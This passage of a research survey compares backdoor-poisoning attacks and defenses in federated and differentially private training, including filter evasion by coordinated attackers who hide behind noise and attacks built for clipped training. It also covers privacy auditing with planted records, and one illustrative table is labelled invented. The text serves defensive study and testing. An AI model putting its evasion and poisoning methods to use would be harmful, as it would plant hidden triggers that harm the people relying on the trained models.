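| Krum, one update | 9.97% | 83.29% | 4.97% | 100% | 10.00% | 33.46% |
| Clipping at the server | 86.05% | 66.99% | 47.10% | 90.65% | 10.00% | 100% |
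| Robust-DPFL | 97.43% | 0.39% | 76.79% | 2.49% | 33.46% | 1.55% |
| Perfect filter | 98.44% | 0.20% | 78.85% | 2.67% | 36.53% | 4.46% |

Robust-DPFL did almost as well as a perfect filter that removes every malicious update. The median lowered the ASR on MNIST but lost 12 points of accuracy compared with plain averaging. Krum did even worse, partly because the version in the table updates the model with a single client's submission, so averaging can't reduce the noise.

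These results support combining noise with a filter designed for it. Attackers who add the noise have little success, and the filter removes those who send a larger update instead. The defense also worked as the share of malicious clients varied from 1% to 20%. But the noise still lowered accuracy, which no filter can restore. On CIFAR-10, training with noise reached only 36.53% accuracy even with the perfect filter, compared with 68.4% for ordinary federated training under attack.

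The filter is also quite specific to one attack. It reduces millions of parameters to a single number, which an attacker who knows the formula can account for when preparing an update. The main tests didn't include such an attacker. K-means always returns two groups, so the server would discard some honest clients' updates even in a round with no attack. Qi and colleagues also found that stronger privacy slightly reduced the filter's robustness, possibly because more noise makes honest and malicious updates harder to separate.

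### Six filters under local noise

Li and colleagues tested general-purpose filters against attackers who add the required noise and attackers who skip it. In their MNIST experiments, the server picked 30 of 120 clients per round, and six of the 30 were malicious. Half of the malicious clients' images had an 8×8 white square near the top-right corner and the attacker's label. Each client drew about half its data from one class, so the data also differed between honest clients. The honest clients ran DP-SGD, and the results below are for ε = 1.

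| Filter | ASR, attackers add noise | Accuracy | Kept, malicious / honest | ASR, attackers skip noise | Accuracy | Kept, malicious / honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 79% | – | 99.7% | 83% | – |
| DeepSight | 84% | 79% | 100% / 100% | 13% | 82% | 4% / 100% |
| Krum | 42% | 65% | 41% / 56% | 99.98% | 77% | 98% / 42% |
| FLAME | 65% | 55% | 41% / 56% | 13% | 64% | 2% / 66% |
| MESAS | 71% | 69% | 90% / 79% | 96% | 72% | 73% / 97% |
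| FreqFed | 61% | 64% | 42% / 56% | 99.98% | 79% | 97% / 42% |
| FLShield | 91% | 11% | 38% / 37% | 48% | 11% | 37% / 37% |

Noise alone was a poor defense here. Even when every attacker added it, the ASR was 77%, and at ε = 5 it was 97%. Both are far higher than the 14.5% that Qi and colleagues measured with slightly fewer attackers and noise that overwhelmed the gradients. Weaker noise would explain both this gap and why attackers here could bring the ASR close to 100% just by skipping the noise.

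When the attackers skipped the noise, DeepSight removed nearly all of their updates, kept every honest one and reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. FLAME also caught the attackers, but it discarded a third of the honest updates and left the model with 64% accuracy. Krum and FreqFed increased the attackers' influence. Krum kept about six malicious updates and ten of the 24 honest ones, so the attackers' share of the average rose from 20% to 37%. The distance calculation predicts this result for Krum, since noiseless updates lie closer to the center.

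When the attackers added the noise, DeepSight kept all 30 updates. Krum, FLAME and FreqFed each kept about 16, and they kept honest updates at only a slightly higher rate, so the attackers' share fell from 20% to about 15%. But averaging 16 noisy updates instead of 30 leaves about 37% more noise, which probably accounts for much of the lost accuracy. FLAME, which also adds its own noise, lost the most accuracy.

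FLShield's results provide little evidence about backdoors, because an accuracy of 11% on ten digits is about what guessing would give. The same problem appears at ε = 0.5 when attackers add noise and there is no filter. The ASR was 99.96% in that case, but accuracy was 11.35%. Ones make up exactly 11.35% of the MNIST test set, so a model that labeled every image a "1" would have the same accuracy.

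A defender has to choose a filter without knowing which kind of attacker it will face, and the attacker can pick whichever approach works better. At ε = 1, FLAME has the lowest worst-case ASR of the six, at 65%, compared with 84% for DeepSight and 99.98% for Krum. FLAME still fails as a defense at that rate, and the model classifies little more than half the digits correctly.

### When the noise hides less

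At ε = 5, the noise multiplier was 10.7 instead of 45.2, which makes the noise term in the cosine formula 18 times smaller. Some filters could then recognize attackers despite their noise. FreqFed kept only 7% of malicious updates, cutting the ASR from 97% to 12% and leaving accuracy unchanged at 89%. FLAME cut the ASR only to 69%. When data was spread evenly across clients, however, FLAME kept just 2% of malicious updates, and the ASR was 11% at 92% accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that noise undermines existing filters, which fits their results at ε = 1 much better than those at ε = 5.

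The formula gives a rough idea of why. Each client had about 500 images if the data were divided equally, and it used all of them in each of five steps per round. A rough estimate doesn't need the network's exact size, so this one assumes a million parameters and the most favorable gradients. At ε = 5, two malicious updates with an original cosine of 0.9 would have a noisy cosine of about 0.0098, nearly ten times the random variation. At ε = 1, the noisy cosine would be about 0.00055, only half the random variation and very hard to detect.

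A loose clipping bound also makes malicious updates harder to filter out. When Li and colleagues doubled the bound C from 10 to 20 at ε = 5, accuracy under FreqFed barely changed, but the ASR rose from 12% to 86%, and the filter kept 36% of malicious updates instead of 7%. If the cosine formula held exactly, C would cancel and doubling it would have no effect. It probably didn't hold exactly because many gradients were already shorter than 10, so the looser bound added noise without lengthening them. A defender who combines local DP with a filter should therefore set C no higher than accuracy requires.

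The results also depend on the number of attackers. With two malicious clients out of 30 at ε = 5, noise alone left an ASR of 41%. Adding FLAME reduced it to 14% if the attackers added noise and 11% if they skipped it, with an accuracy of 87% to 88%. This is the most encouraging result for combining local noise with an existing filter. FreqFed did equally well when the two attackers added noise, but when they skipped it, FreqFed accepted nearly all of their updates and the ASR was 99.6%.

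Results on text were much less encouraging. The task was to classify tweets as positive or negative, and the attackers poisoned unusual examples that honest clients seldom have. With six attackers who all added noise at ε = 1, the ASR was 98.9% without a filter, so the noise had almost no effect. FLAME lowered it to 62%, or to 42% if the attackers skipped the noise. But accuracy was only between 51% and 54%, about the same as random guessing, which would also give triggered tweets the attacker's label about half the time.

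Li and colleagues found that malicious clients who coordinate can use noise to hide from filters without weakening the backdoor. Their average ASR was 90.3% across six filters and four datasets, compared with 57.5% for uncoordinated attackers who added noise and 51.9% for those who didn't.

### What the countermeasures cost

Li and colleagues considered several ways to stop coordinated clients, and each had a serious drawback. One was for the server to add its own noise after averaging, on top of the clients' noise. When they tightened the server's privacy guarantee on MNIST from almost none to a strong one, the attack success rate fell from 99.91% to 42.45%, but accuracy fell from 88.24% to 11.18%. Honest updates carried noise from both the client and the server, while malicious ones effectively carried only the server's.

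An accuracy of 11.18% means the server made the model useless, so the lower ASR is weak evidence that the backdoor was suppressed. A milder setting might offer a usable compromise, but the reported figures give no evidence of one.

Another option is to discard a random share of all updates each round to try to disrupt the attackers' coordination. In a test with four malicious clients at ε = 1, this lowered the ASR only slightly, and accuracy fell more noticeably. As with the filters, averaging fewer honest updates leaves more of their noise in the model.

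Coordination takes time, so the server could also set a deadline. Li and colleagues estimate that an honest client training ResNet-18 over a fast connection would need about 5.9 seconds per round, and a malicious client coordinating with others about 6.7. A deadline of around 6 seconds would separate them in theory. But training times on phones and hospital computers vary by far more than 0.8 seconds, so a strict deadline would mostly exclude honest clients with slower equipment, and the shared model would learn less from their data.

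Limiting how many malicious clients can join may help more than any of these. When the server chose clients at random from a pool with 10% malicious members, coordinated attackers had an ASR of 91% on MNIST at ε = 1 with no filter. With 5% malicious members, the ASR was 38%. Adding FLAME to the 5% case raised the ASR to 72% and lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%, while adding DeepSight lowered the ASR from 38% to 28% with no loss of accuracy. Limiting malicious clients is easier for a group of hospitals, which can check who its members are, than for a phone app with open registration, where one attacker may be able to create many accounts.

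### Adding noise after filtering

Local noise causes trouble for filters because it comes first. Nguyen and colleagues designed FLAME for the opposite order, with clients sending noiseless updates and the server adding noise at the end:

1. The server measures the cosine distance between every pair of local models and groups them with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that decides the number of groups from the data.
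2. It discards the models outside the main group.
3. It clips the remaining updates to the median length.
4. It averages them and adds Gaussian noise to the result.

The clustering method matters because an attacker can plant several different backdoors at once. If a filter always sorts models into two groups, for example, an attacker with two or more distinct backdoors can probably get at least one grouped with the honest models. Clipping to the median update length also has an advantage over using a fixed bound, because honest updates usually get shorter as training progresses and the median shrinks with them. As long as fewer than half the clients are malicious, which FLAME assumes throughout, they can't push the median above the length of the longest honest update.

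Nguyen and colleagues don't expect the filter to catch every attacker. An attacker whose update stays close to the honest direction will get through, but they argue that such an update also does less damage. The filter removes the models that deviate most, clipping limits the ones that attackers have scaled up, and noise counters the malicious influence that remains.

Filtering out malicious updates reduces how much noise the server needs. Suppose six of 30 clients are malicious and each update has the maximum length S. Without a filter, the attackers can move the average by 6S/30, or 0.2S. If the filter removes five of them, the last one can move it by S/25, or 0.04S. The server can then add a fifth as much noise and keep the same ratio of noise to malicious influence on the average. This helps honest training because every parameter receives less noise.

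Like weak DP, FLAME uses noise to weaken attacks and doesn't aim for a particular privacy budget. Earlier defenses of this kind found the noise level by trial and error, which is difficult for a server with no training data and no examples of the attack. FLAME estimates the noise level from the updates, and Nguyen and colleagues prove a bound on how much noise is enough under their assumptions. They report that FLAME removed backdoors with a negligible effect on ordinary performance in image classification, word prediction and intrusion detection on networks of smart devices. They also found that combining clustering, clipping and noise without tuning them gave poor results.

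Those results don't carry over to clients that add local noise. In the MNIST tests at ε = 1, FLAME retained attackers and honest clients at similar rates once everyone had added noise, and its accuracy was 24 points below that of plain averaging. FLAME was also one of the six filters that the coordinated attackers evaded, despite the extra noise the server adds in step 4. Using FLAME as designed requires trusting the server with noiseless updates, as central DP does. The server could then raise the noise in step 4 to meet a real privacy budget, but its privacy calculation would have to account for the filter and the median, because both depend on the clients' data.

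*DP-BREM* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2025) is a more recent attempt to combine differential privacy with resistance to malicious clients. It uses client momentum, a running average of each client's updates across rounds. Averaging should help separate attackers from honest clients, because an attacker's push toward the backdoor persists from round to round.

The cosine formula suggests how much this could help against local noise. If a client's gradient stayed the same, a plain average over R rounds would divide the noise term by R. In the example with a million parameters, the term is 244, so reducing the noise to the length of the gradient would take about 244 rounds. A hospital that participates in every round might reach that number, though its gradients would change over those rounds. In the MNIST experiments of Li and colleagues, each client took part in only about 25 rounds, and a phone might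 take part in one or two.

### Secure aggregation hides what filters need

All of these filters have to examine individual updates or the models built from them. Secure aggregation prevents that by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates. Li and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation makes the filters they tested unusable, along with most other published defenses against backdoors in federated learning. The backdoor is unaffected because the sum is the same as without encryption. Robust-DPFL has the same problem as the other filters, since the server can't calculate each client's score from the sum.

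Local noise and secure aggregation can both protect clients from a curious server, but both interfere with filtering. With local noise, the server can see each update but may not be able to tell which are malicious. Secure aggregation gives the server an accurate sum but hides the individual updates, so it cannot filter them.

Nguyen and colleagues also developed a version of FLAME that runs under secure multi-party computation, cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a result together without seeing each other's inputs. The filter can then compare updates that no single party can read. This removes the conflict in principle, but the comparisons add to the computation the cryptography requires. Each round has 435 pairs of updates to compare with 30 clients, and 499,500 with 1,000 clients. For a model with a million parameters, each comparison involves about a million multiplications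 on hidden numbers.

Clipping is much easier to combine with secure aggregation, because it applies to one update at a time and zero-knowledge proofs can enforce it. The server can then add central noise to the sum. Together, clipping and noise limit how far each attacker can move the model, including those who leave out their local noise, but they don't identify the attackers.

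## Testing whether the noise works

Several results that seemed to favor noise are less convincing with the right comparison. In Naseri and colleagues' handwriting test, for example, central DP cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 6%, but clipping alone at the same bound cut it to 7%. A defender can avoid this mistake by planning the comparisons before training any models.

### The procedure

1. Decide how many records or clients the attacker controls, what it knows, and whether it can change the training code. Otherwise a defense may look strong only because the attack was weak. At ε = 1, DP-SGD blocked the patch attack of Razmi and colleagues on 10% of a class, but the ASR climbed at larger shares.
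2. Train each version of the model on clean data, then count how often it gives triggered test inputs the attacker's label. Without this base rate, a defender may mistake ordinary errors for a backdoor. The optimized trigger in *DOPA* succeeded 50.38% of the time on a model that no attacker had touched.
3. Train on the poisoned data with no defense, with clipping only, with noise only where possible, and with both. This prevents the defender from crediting noise for a drop that clipping caused.
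4. Compare the defenses at the same clean accuracy. Otherwise the winner may be a model that has learned nothing, like the ones with 11% accuracy on ten digits in Li and colleagues' filter tests.
5. Vary the number of poisoned records, because a defense that stops one attack may fail against a larger one. Waheed and colleagues found that DP-SGD stopped 67 poisoned sentences but not 3,367. It is worth including very small attacks too, since *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) presents attacks that need only one poisoned record.
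6. Repeat every run with different random seeds, so that one lucky run does not pass for protection.
7. Repeat the attack with an attacker who knows the defense. A defense that stops only standard attacks can otherwise seem secure. In Borgnia and colleagues' tests, poison designed with DP-SGD in mind raised the attack's success from 1% to 40%.

The noise-only run in step 3 is awkward because DP-SGD sets its noise to zC, and without clipping there is no C. The defender can use the same absolute amount of noise as in the combined run. But in federated learning, an attacker who faces no clipping can scale up its update until the noise hardly matters, so the defender learns little from a noise-only run. Removing the noise, as Razmi and colleagues did with PATE, is easier and often more informative.

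For step 4, the defender can adjust the learning rate or the length of training until the accuracies match. The defender should not use the attacker's trigger to choose these settings, because a real defender won't have it. The comparison should also include an ordinary model whose training is stopped early at the same accuracy.

The damage score that Oprea and Jagielski used on MNIST puts several of these comparisons together. With ASR as the measure of damage, it is

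vulnerability = (defended ASR with poison − undefended ASR without poison) / (undefended ASR with poison − undefended ASR without poison).

If poisoning raises an undefended model's ASR from 1% to 98%, and the defended model's ASR is 20%, the score is 19/97, or about 0.2.

They also measure "friendly fire", the harm a defense does to inputs the attacker isn't targeting. They define it as the chance that the defense raises the model's loss on an input by more than a chosen amount. On MNIST, their private method without clipping had a median friendly fire of 37% at ε = 0.5 and 19% at ε = 2, counting loss increases above 0.1. For clipping without noise, the median was at most 3%, even though they counted increases as small as 0.01. A defender can calculate friendly fire separately for rare groups, since harm to them may barely affect overall accuracy.

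The number of seeds needed depends on how much the results vary between training runs. If a backdoor takes hold in none of ten runs, then at 95% confidence it could still take hold in up to 26% of runs. Testing more images on the same ten models would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the training.

### How a backdoor measures privacy

The same experiment can test a privacy claim. By group privacy, k added records can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(kε), ignoring δ. If an attack raises it by more, the claimed ε must be wrong.

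Take a particular outcome, such as the trained model labeling one patched cat "dog". Let p₁ be its probability when the training data include k poisoned records, and p₀ its probability when they don't. Then p₁ ≤ e^(kε) · p₀, and rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln(p₁/p₀) / k.

If the probabilities are 60% and 5%, their ratio is 12, and its natural logarithm is 2.48. With one poisoned record, ε must be at least 2.48, so a developer who claimed ε = 1 has made an error in the code or the accounting. With eight poisoned records, the lower bound is only 0.31, so the claim could be true.

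An attack that succeeds with few records proves that ε is large, but a failed attack doesn't prove that ε is small, because a better attack might succeed.

Under the add-or-remove definition, altering an existing record counts as two changes, so the defender has to divide by 2k instead of k. Jagielski and colleagues prove the simple formula for δ = 0. When δ is positive, the allowance for k records grows faster than k. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that dividing a group measurement by k is not formally valid. In the example with eight records and δ = 10⁻⁵, the correction is only about 0.03 percentage points, but it can be large at higher values of ε.

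### Why an audit needs so many models

The probabilities p₁ and p₀ are over the randomness of training, so the defender has to estimate them by training many models. The defender then computes a confidence interval for each probability and uses the ends that make the ratio smallest, because the difference between the observed rates could be due to chance.

Suppose the attack succeeds in 12 of 20 poisoned runs (60%) and the same outcome occurs in one of 20 clean runs (5%). At 99% confidence, the first rate could be as low as 30% and the second as high as 32%, so the experiment gives no positive lower bound on ε. With the same rates in 500 poisoned and 500 clean runs, the limits are about 54% and 8%, and the lower bound on ε for one poisoned record is about 1.9.

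The number of runs also limits the largest ε that an audit can detect. Jagielski and colleagues calculate that a perfect attack, with 500 successes in 500 poisoned runs and none in 500 clean ones, proves only that ε is at least 4.54. If the attack uses eight records, the limit falls to 0.57. By the same calculation, proving that ε is at least 8 with one record would take about 16,000 poisoned runs and 16,000 clean ones.

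### An attack designed for clipping

Jagielski and colleagues used this method to audit DP-SGD, poisoning the training data to measure privacy. This reversed the argument of Ma and colleagues, who used a privacy guarantee to limit poisoning. Ordinary backdoors worked poorly for the audit because clipping alone nearly hid the effect of the corner patch.

Logistic regression shows why. For a poisoned input x with label y, the gradient with respect to the weights w is

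ℓ′(w · x + b, y) · x,

where ℓ′ measures how wrong the model is about the label and b is a constant that the model also learns. An ordinary attack relies on a badly wrong label to make ℓ′ large. Without clipping, doubling ℓ′ halves the number of poisoned records the attacker needs. With clipping, any gradient longer than C is cut to C, and a worse label gains nothing.

Their attack for clipped training, ClipBKD, relies on the direction of the gradient instead. It repeats one artificial input that points in the direction in which the clean data vary least. This input has about the same length as a normal one, and it is given the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

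They tested it on three datasets, which they reduced to save time:

- Fashion-MNIST, with 6,000 training images of T-shirts and trousers.
- CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images of airplanes and automobiles, using a network pretrained on CIFAR-100.
- Purchase-100, with 10,000 shopping records in 100 groups.

For each dataset, they trained logistic regression and a small two-layer network with 1, 2, 4 or 8 poisoned records. They trained 500 clean and 500 poisoned models to choose the threshold for calling a model backdoored, then another 500 of each to measure ε. Measuring ε on the first set would exaggerate it if the threshold fit those models by luck.

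The table shows the best lower bound over the four numbers of poisoned records, for two-layer networks with C = 1. A fixed start means that every model begins from the same weights, and a random start means that the initial weights differ from run to run.

| Theoretical ε | Fashion-MNIST, fixed start | Fashion-MNIST, random start | Purchase-100, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
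| 2 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| No noise (infinite) | 4.54 | 0.42 | 3.08 |

With a fixed initialization, the measured values are about four to seven times smaller than the theoretical ones. The true ε lies between the two, but the experiment can't determine where. On Fashion-MNIST, ClipBKD outperformed ordinary backdoors by an average factor of 3.84. On CIFAR-10, ordinary backdoors never gave a positive bound.

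In the last row, training used no noise and so had no privacy guarantee, yet the measured ε on Fashion-MNIST with a random start was only 0.42. It was 0.10 with tighter clipping (C = 0.5) and 0.79 with looser clipping (C = 2). Jagielski and colleagues conclude that their measurements depended more on the clipping bound than on the noise. Every Fashion-MNIST model had a training accuracy between 96% and 98%, so accuracy would not have revealed the difference. Someone testing a backdoor defense only on noisy models could easily credit the noise with effects of clipping and random initial weights.

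### Audits since 2020

Later researchers have tried to get closer to the theoretical ε with fewer models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers against three goals: an audit should need only one or two training runs, leave the training method unmodified, and give a result close to the theoretical ε. Audits have met all three goals for simple methods, such as adding Gaussian noise to a number, but not for DP-SGD.

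Some audits still follow the 2020 design. *PLRV-O* (2025) tested DP-SGD and a proposed alternative with poisoned text. The test used 500 clean and 500 poisoned models to set the threshold and 1,000 more to measure ε. The measured ε was below the theoretical value for both methods.

Modi and colleagues reran ClipBKD with a single planted record at a theoretical ε of 10. They measured an ε of 3.46 on MNIST and 2.93 on CIFAR-10, using 400 models for each. These figures rely on two common shortcuts. The auditors chose the threshold on the same models they used to measure the attack, and they assumed that the error rates follow a Gaussian curve.

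The shortcuts can greatly increase the measured ε. In another MNIST test by Modi and colleagues, with a blank image as the planted record and 400 models, ε was 3.71 with both shortcuts. It fell to 0.18 when they held out half the models and dropped the Gaussian assumption. With 1,000 models, the figures were 4.01 and 0.89. Modi and colleagues note that other audits have come within about 30% of the theoretical ε, but these used the same shortcuts. A defender comparing published audits should check how each threshold was chosen.

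Training hundreds of models is impractical for large networks, so many newer audits use a single run. The auditor prepares many different test records, called canaries, and includes a random half of them in the training data. If the finished model lets the auditor guess which ones it trained on, the number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε. Annamalai and colleagues describe the early results as loose, but the method is improving:

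- *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports bounds several times higher than earlier ones for image models, though the gains were less consistent at ε = 1, where the noise hides more.
- *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gets more from one run by adding up the evidence about the canaries over the whole of training.
- *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) aims to avoid extra training altogether. Its bound allows for how easily someone could guess from a record alone whether it was in the training data.

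*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) audits a language model with 12 billion parameters. The researchers prompted the instruction-following version of the same model to write unusual but readable emails, then added 3,000 of them to the fine-tuning data and held back another 3,000 for comparison. They measured how much more likely each email was under the fine-tuned model than under the original. The held-back emails serve the same purpose as the base rate in a backdoor test. The main results are for models trained without DP, so they demonstrate the measuring method but not the protection that noise gives.

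One-run audits can't replace a backdoor test. Their canaries usually differ from one another, so the audits measure how much the model learns from each record separately. Poisoned records share a trigger, so their effects add up. A model could pass an audit with 3,000 different canaries and still learn a trigger that appears in 3,000 records. Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting the same canary several times to study small groups, which is closer to a backdoor attack.

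### When the attacker knows the defense

Modi and colleagues also show how much an audit can depend on the attacker's knowledge. They developed a filter that removes records with unusual gradients during DP-SGD and proved that it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. The filter cut the measured ε to zero against ClipBKD on both datasets.

They then tried to design an image that would evade the filter. The best attempts delayed its removal from about the 6th pass through the data to about the 17th, but the filter always removed it before the 100 passes of training were over. The image they tested was also a weaker attack. Without the filter, the measured ε was 1.96, compared with 2.45 for the image they started from.

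An attacker who could set gradients directly did much better. The attacker inserted one group of 500 records and another of 600 that pushed the model in opposite directions, so they canceled out. The filter removed the first group, so nothing canceled the second. The measured ε for the whole group of records was 4.43 without the filter and 27.26 with it, so the filter weakened protection against this attacker.

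In central training, an attacker usually supplies records and can't choose their gradients, and the researchers failed to reproduce the attack with ordinary inputs. A malicious client in federated learning chooses its own update, so a defender who wants to use such a filter there should also test it against the stronger attack.

### A worked example

The table below is **invented** to show how the results of a complete test might look. The attacker adds 50 or 500 patched images to a training set of 50,000. Each figure is an average over 20 training runs, and the ASRs have a standard error of about two percentage points.

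| Training | Clean accuracy | Base rate | ASR, 50 poisons | ASR, 500 poisons | ASR, 500 poisons, attacker knows the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 92% | 1% | 60% | 98% | 98% |
| No defense, stopped early | 89% | 2% | 38% | 75% | 77% |
| Clipping only | 89% | 1% | 7% | 30% | 85% |
| Noise only | 89% | 2% | 41% | 78% | 90% |
| Clipping and noise | 89% | 2% | 5% | 12% | 70% |
| Clipping and heavy noise | 31% | 9% | 10% | 11% | 12% |

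The defender should discard the bottom row first, even though it has the lowest ASR in the last two columns. Its accuracy is only 31%, and its ASR is barely above its base rate, so the model makes many errors with or without a backdoor.

The four rows at 89% accuracy are a fair comparison. With 500 poisons, stopping early lowers the ASR from 98% to 75%, so a general loss of learning explains part of the benefit. Clipping lowers it to 30%, and adding noise to clipping lowers it to 12%. The noise contributes 18 points, much more than the variation between runs. Noise alone does no better than stopping early, so it helps only when combined with clipping.

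With 50 poisons, clipping alone and clipping with noise differ by two points, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. This result gives a defender who expects only small attacks no reason to add noise, unless the project also needs privacy.

The defense fails when the attacker knows about it (last column). Adding noise to clipping lowers the ASR by 15 points, but only to 70%.

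This failure is consistent with the privacy guarantee. With 500 added records, a rise from 2% to 70% implies only that ε is at least ln(35)/500, or about 0.007. The model could satisfy ε = 1, a strict budget for deep learning, and still contain this backdoor.
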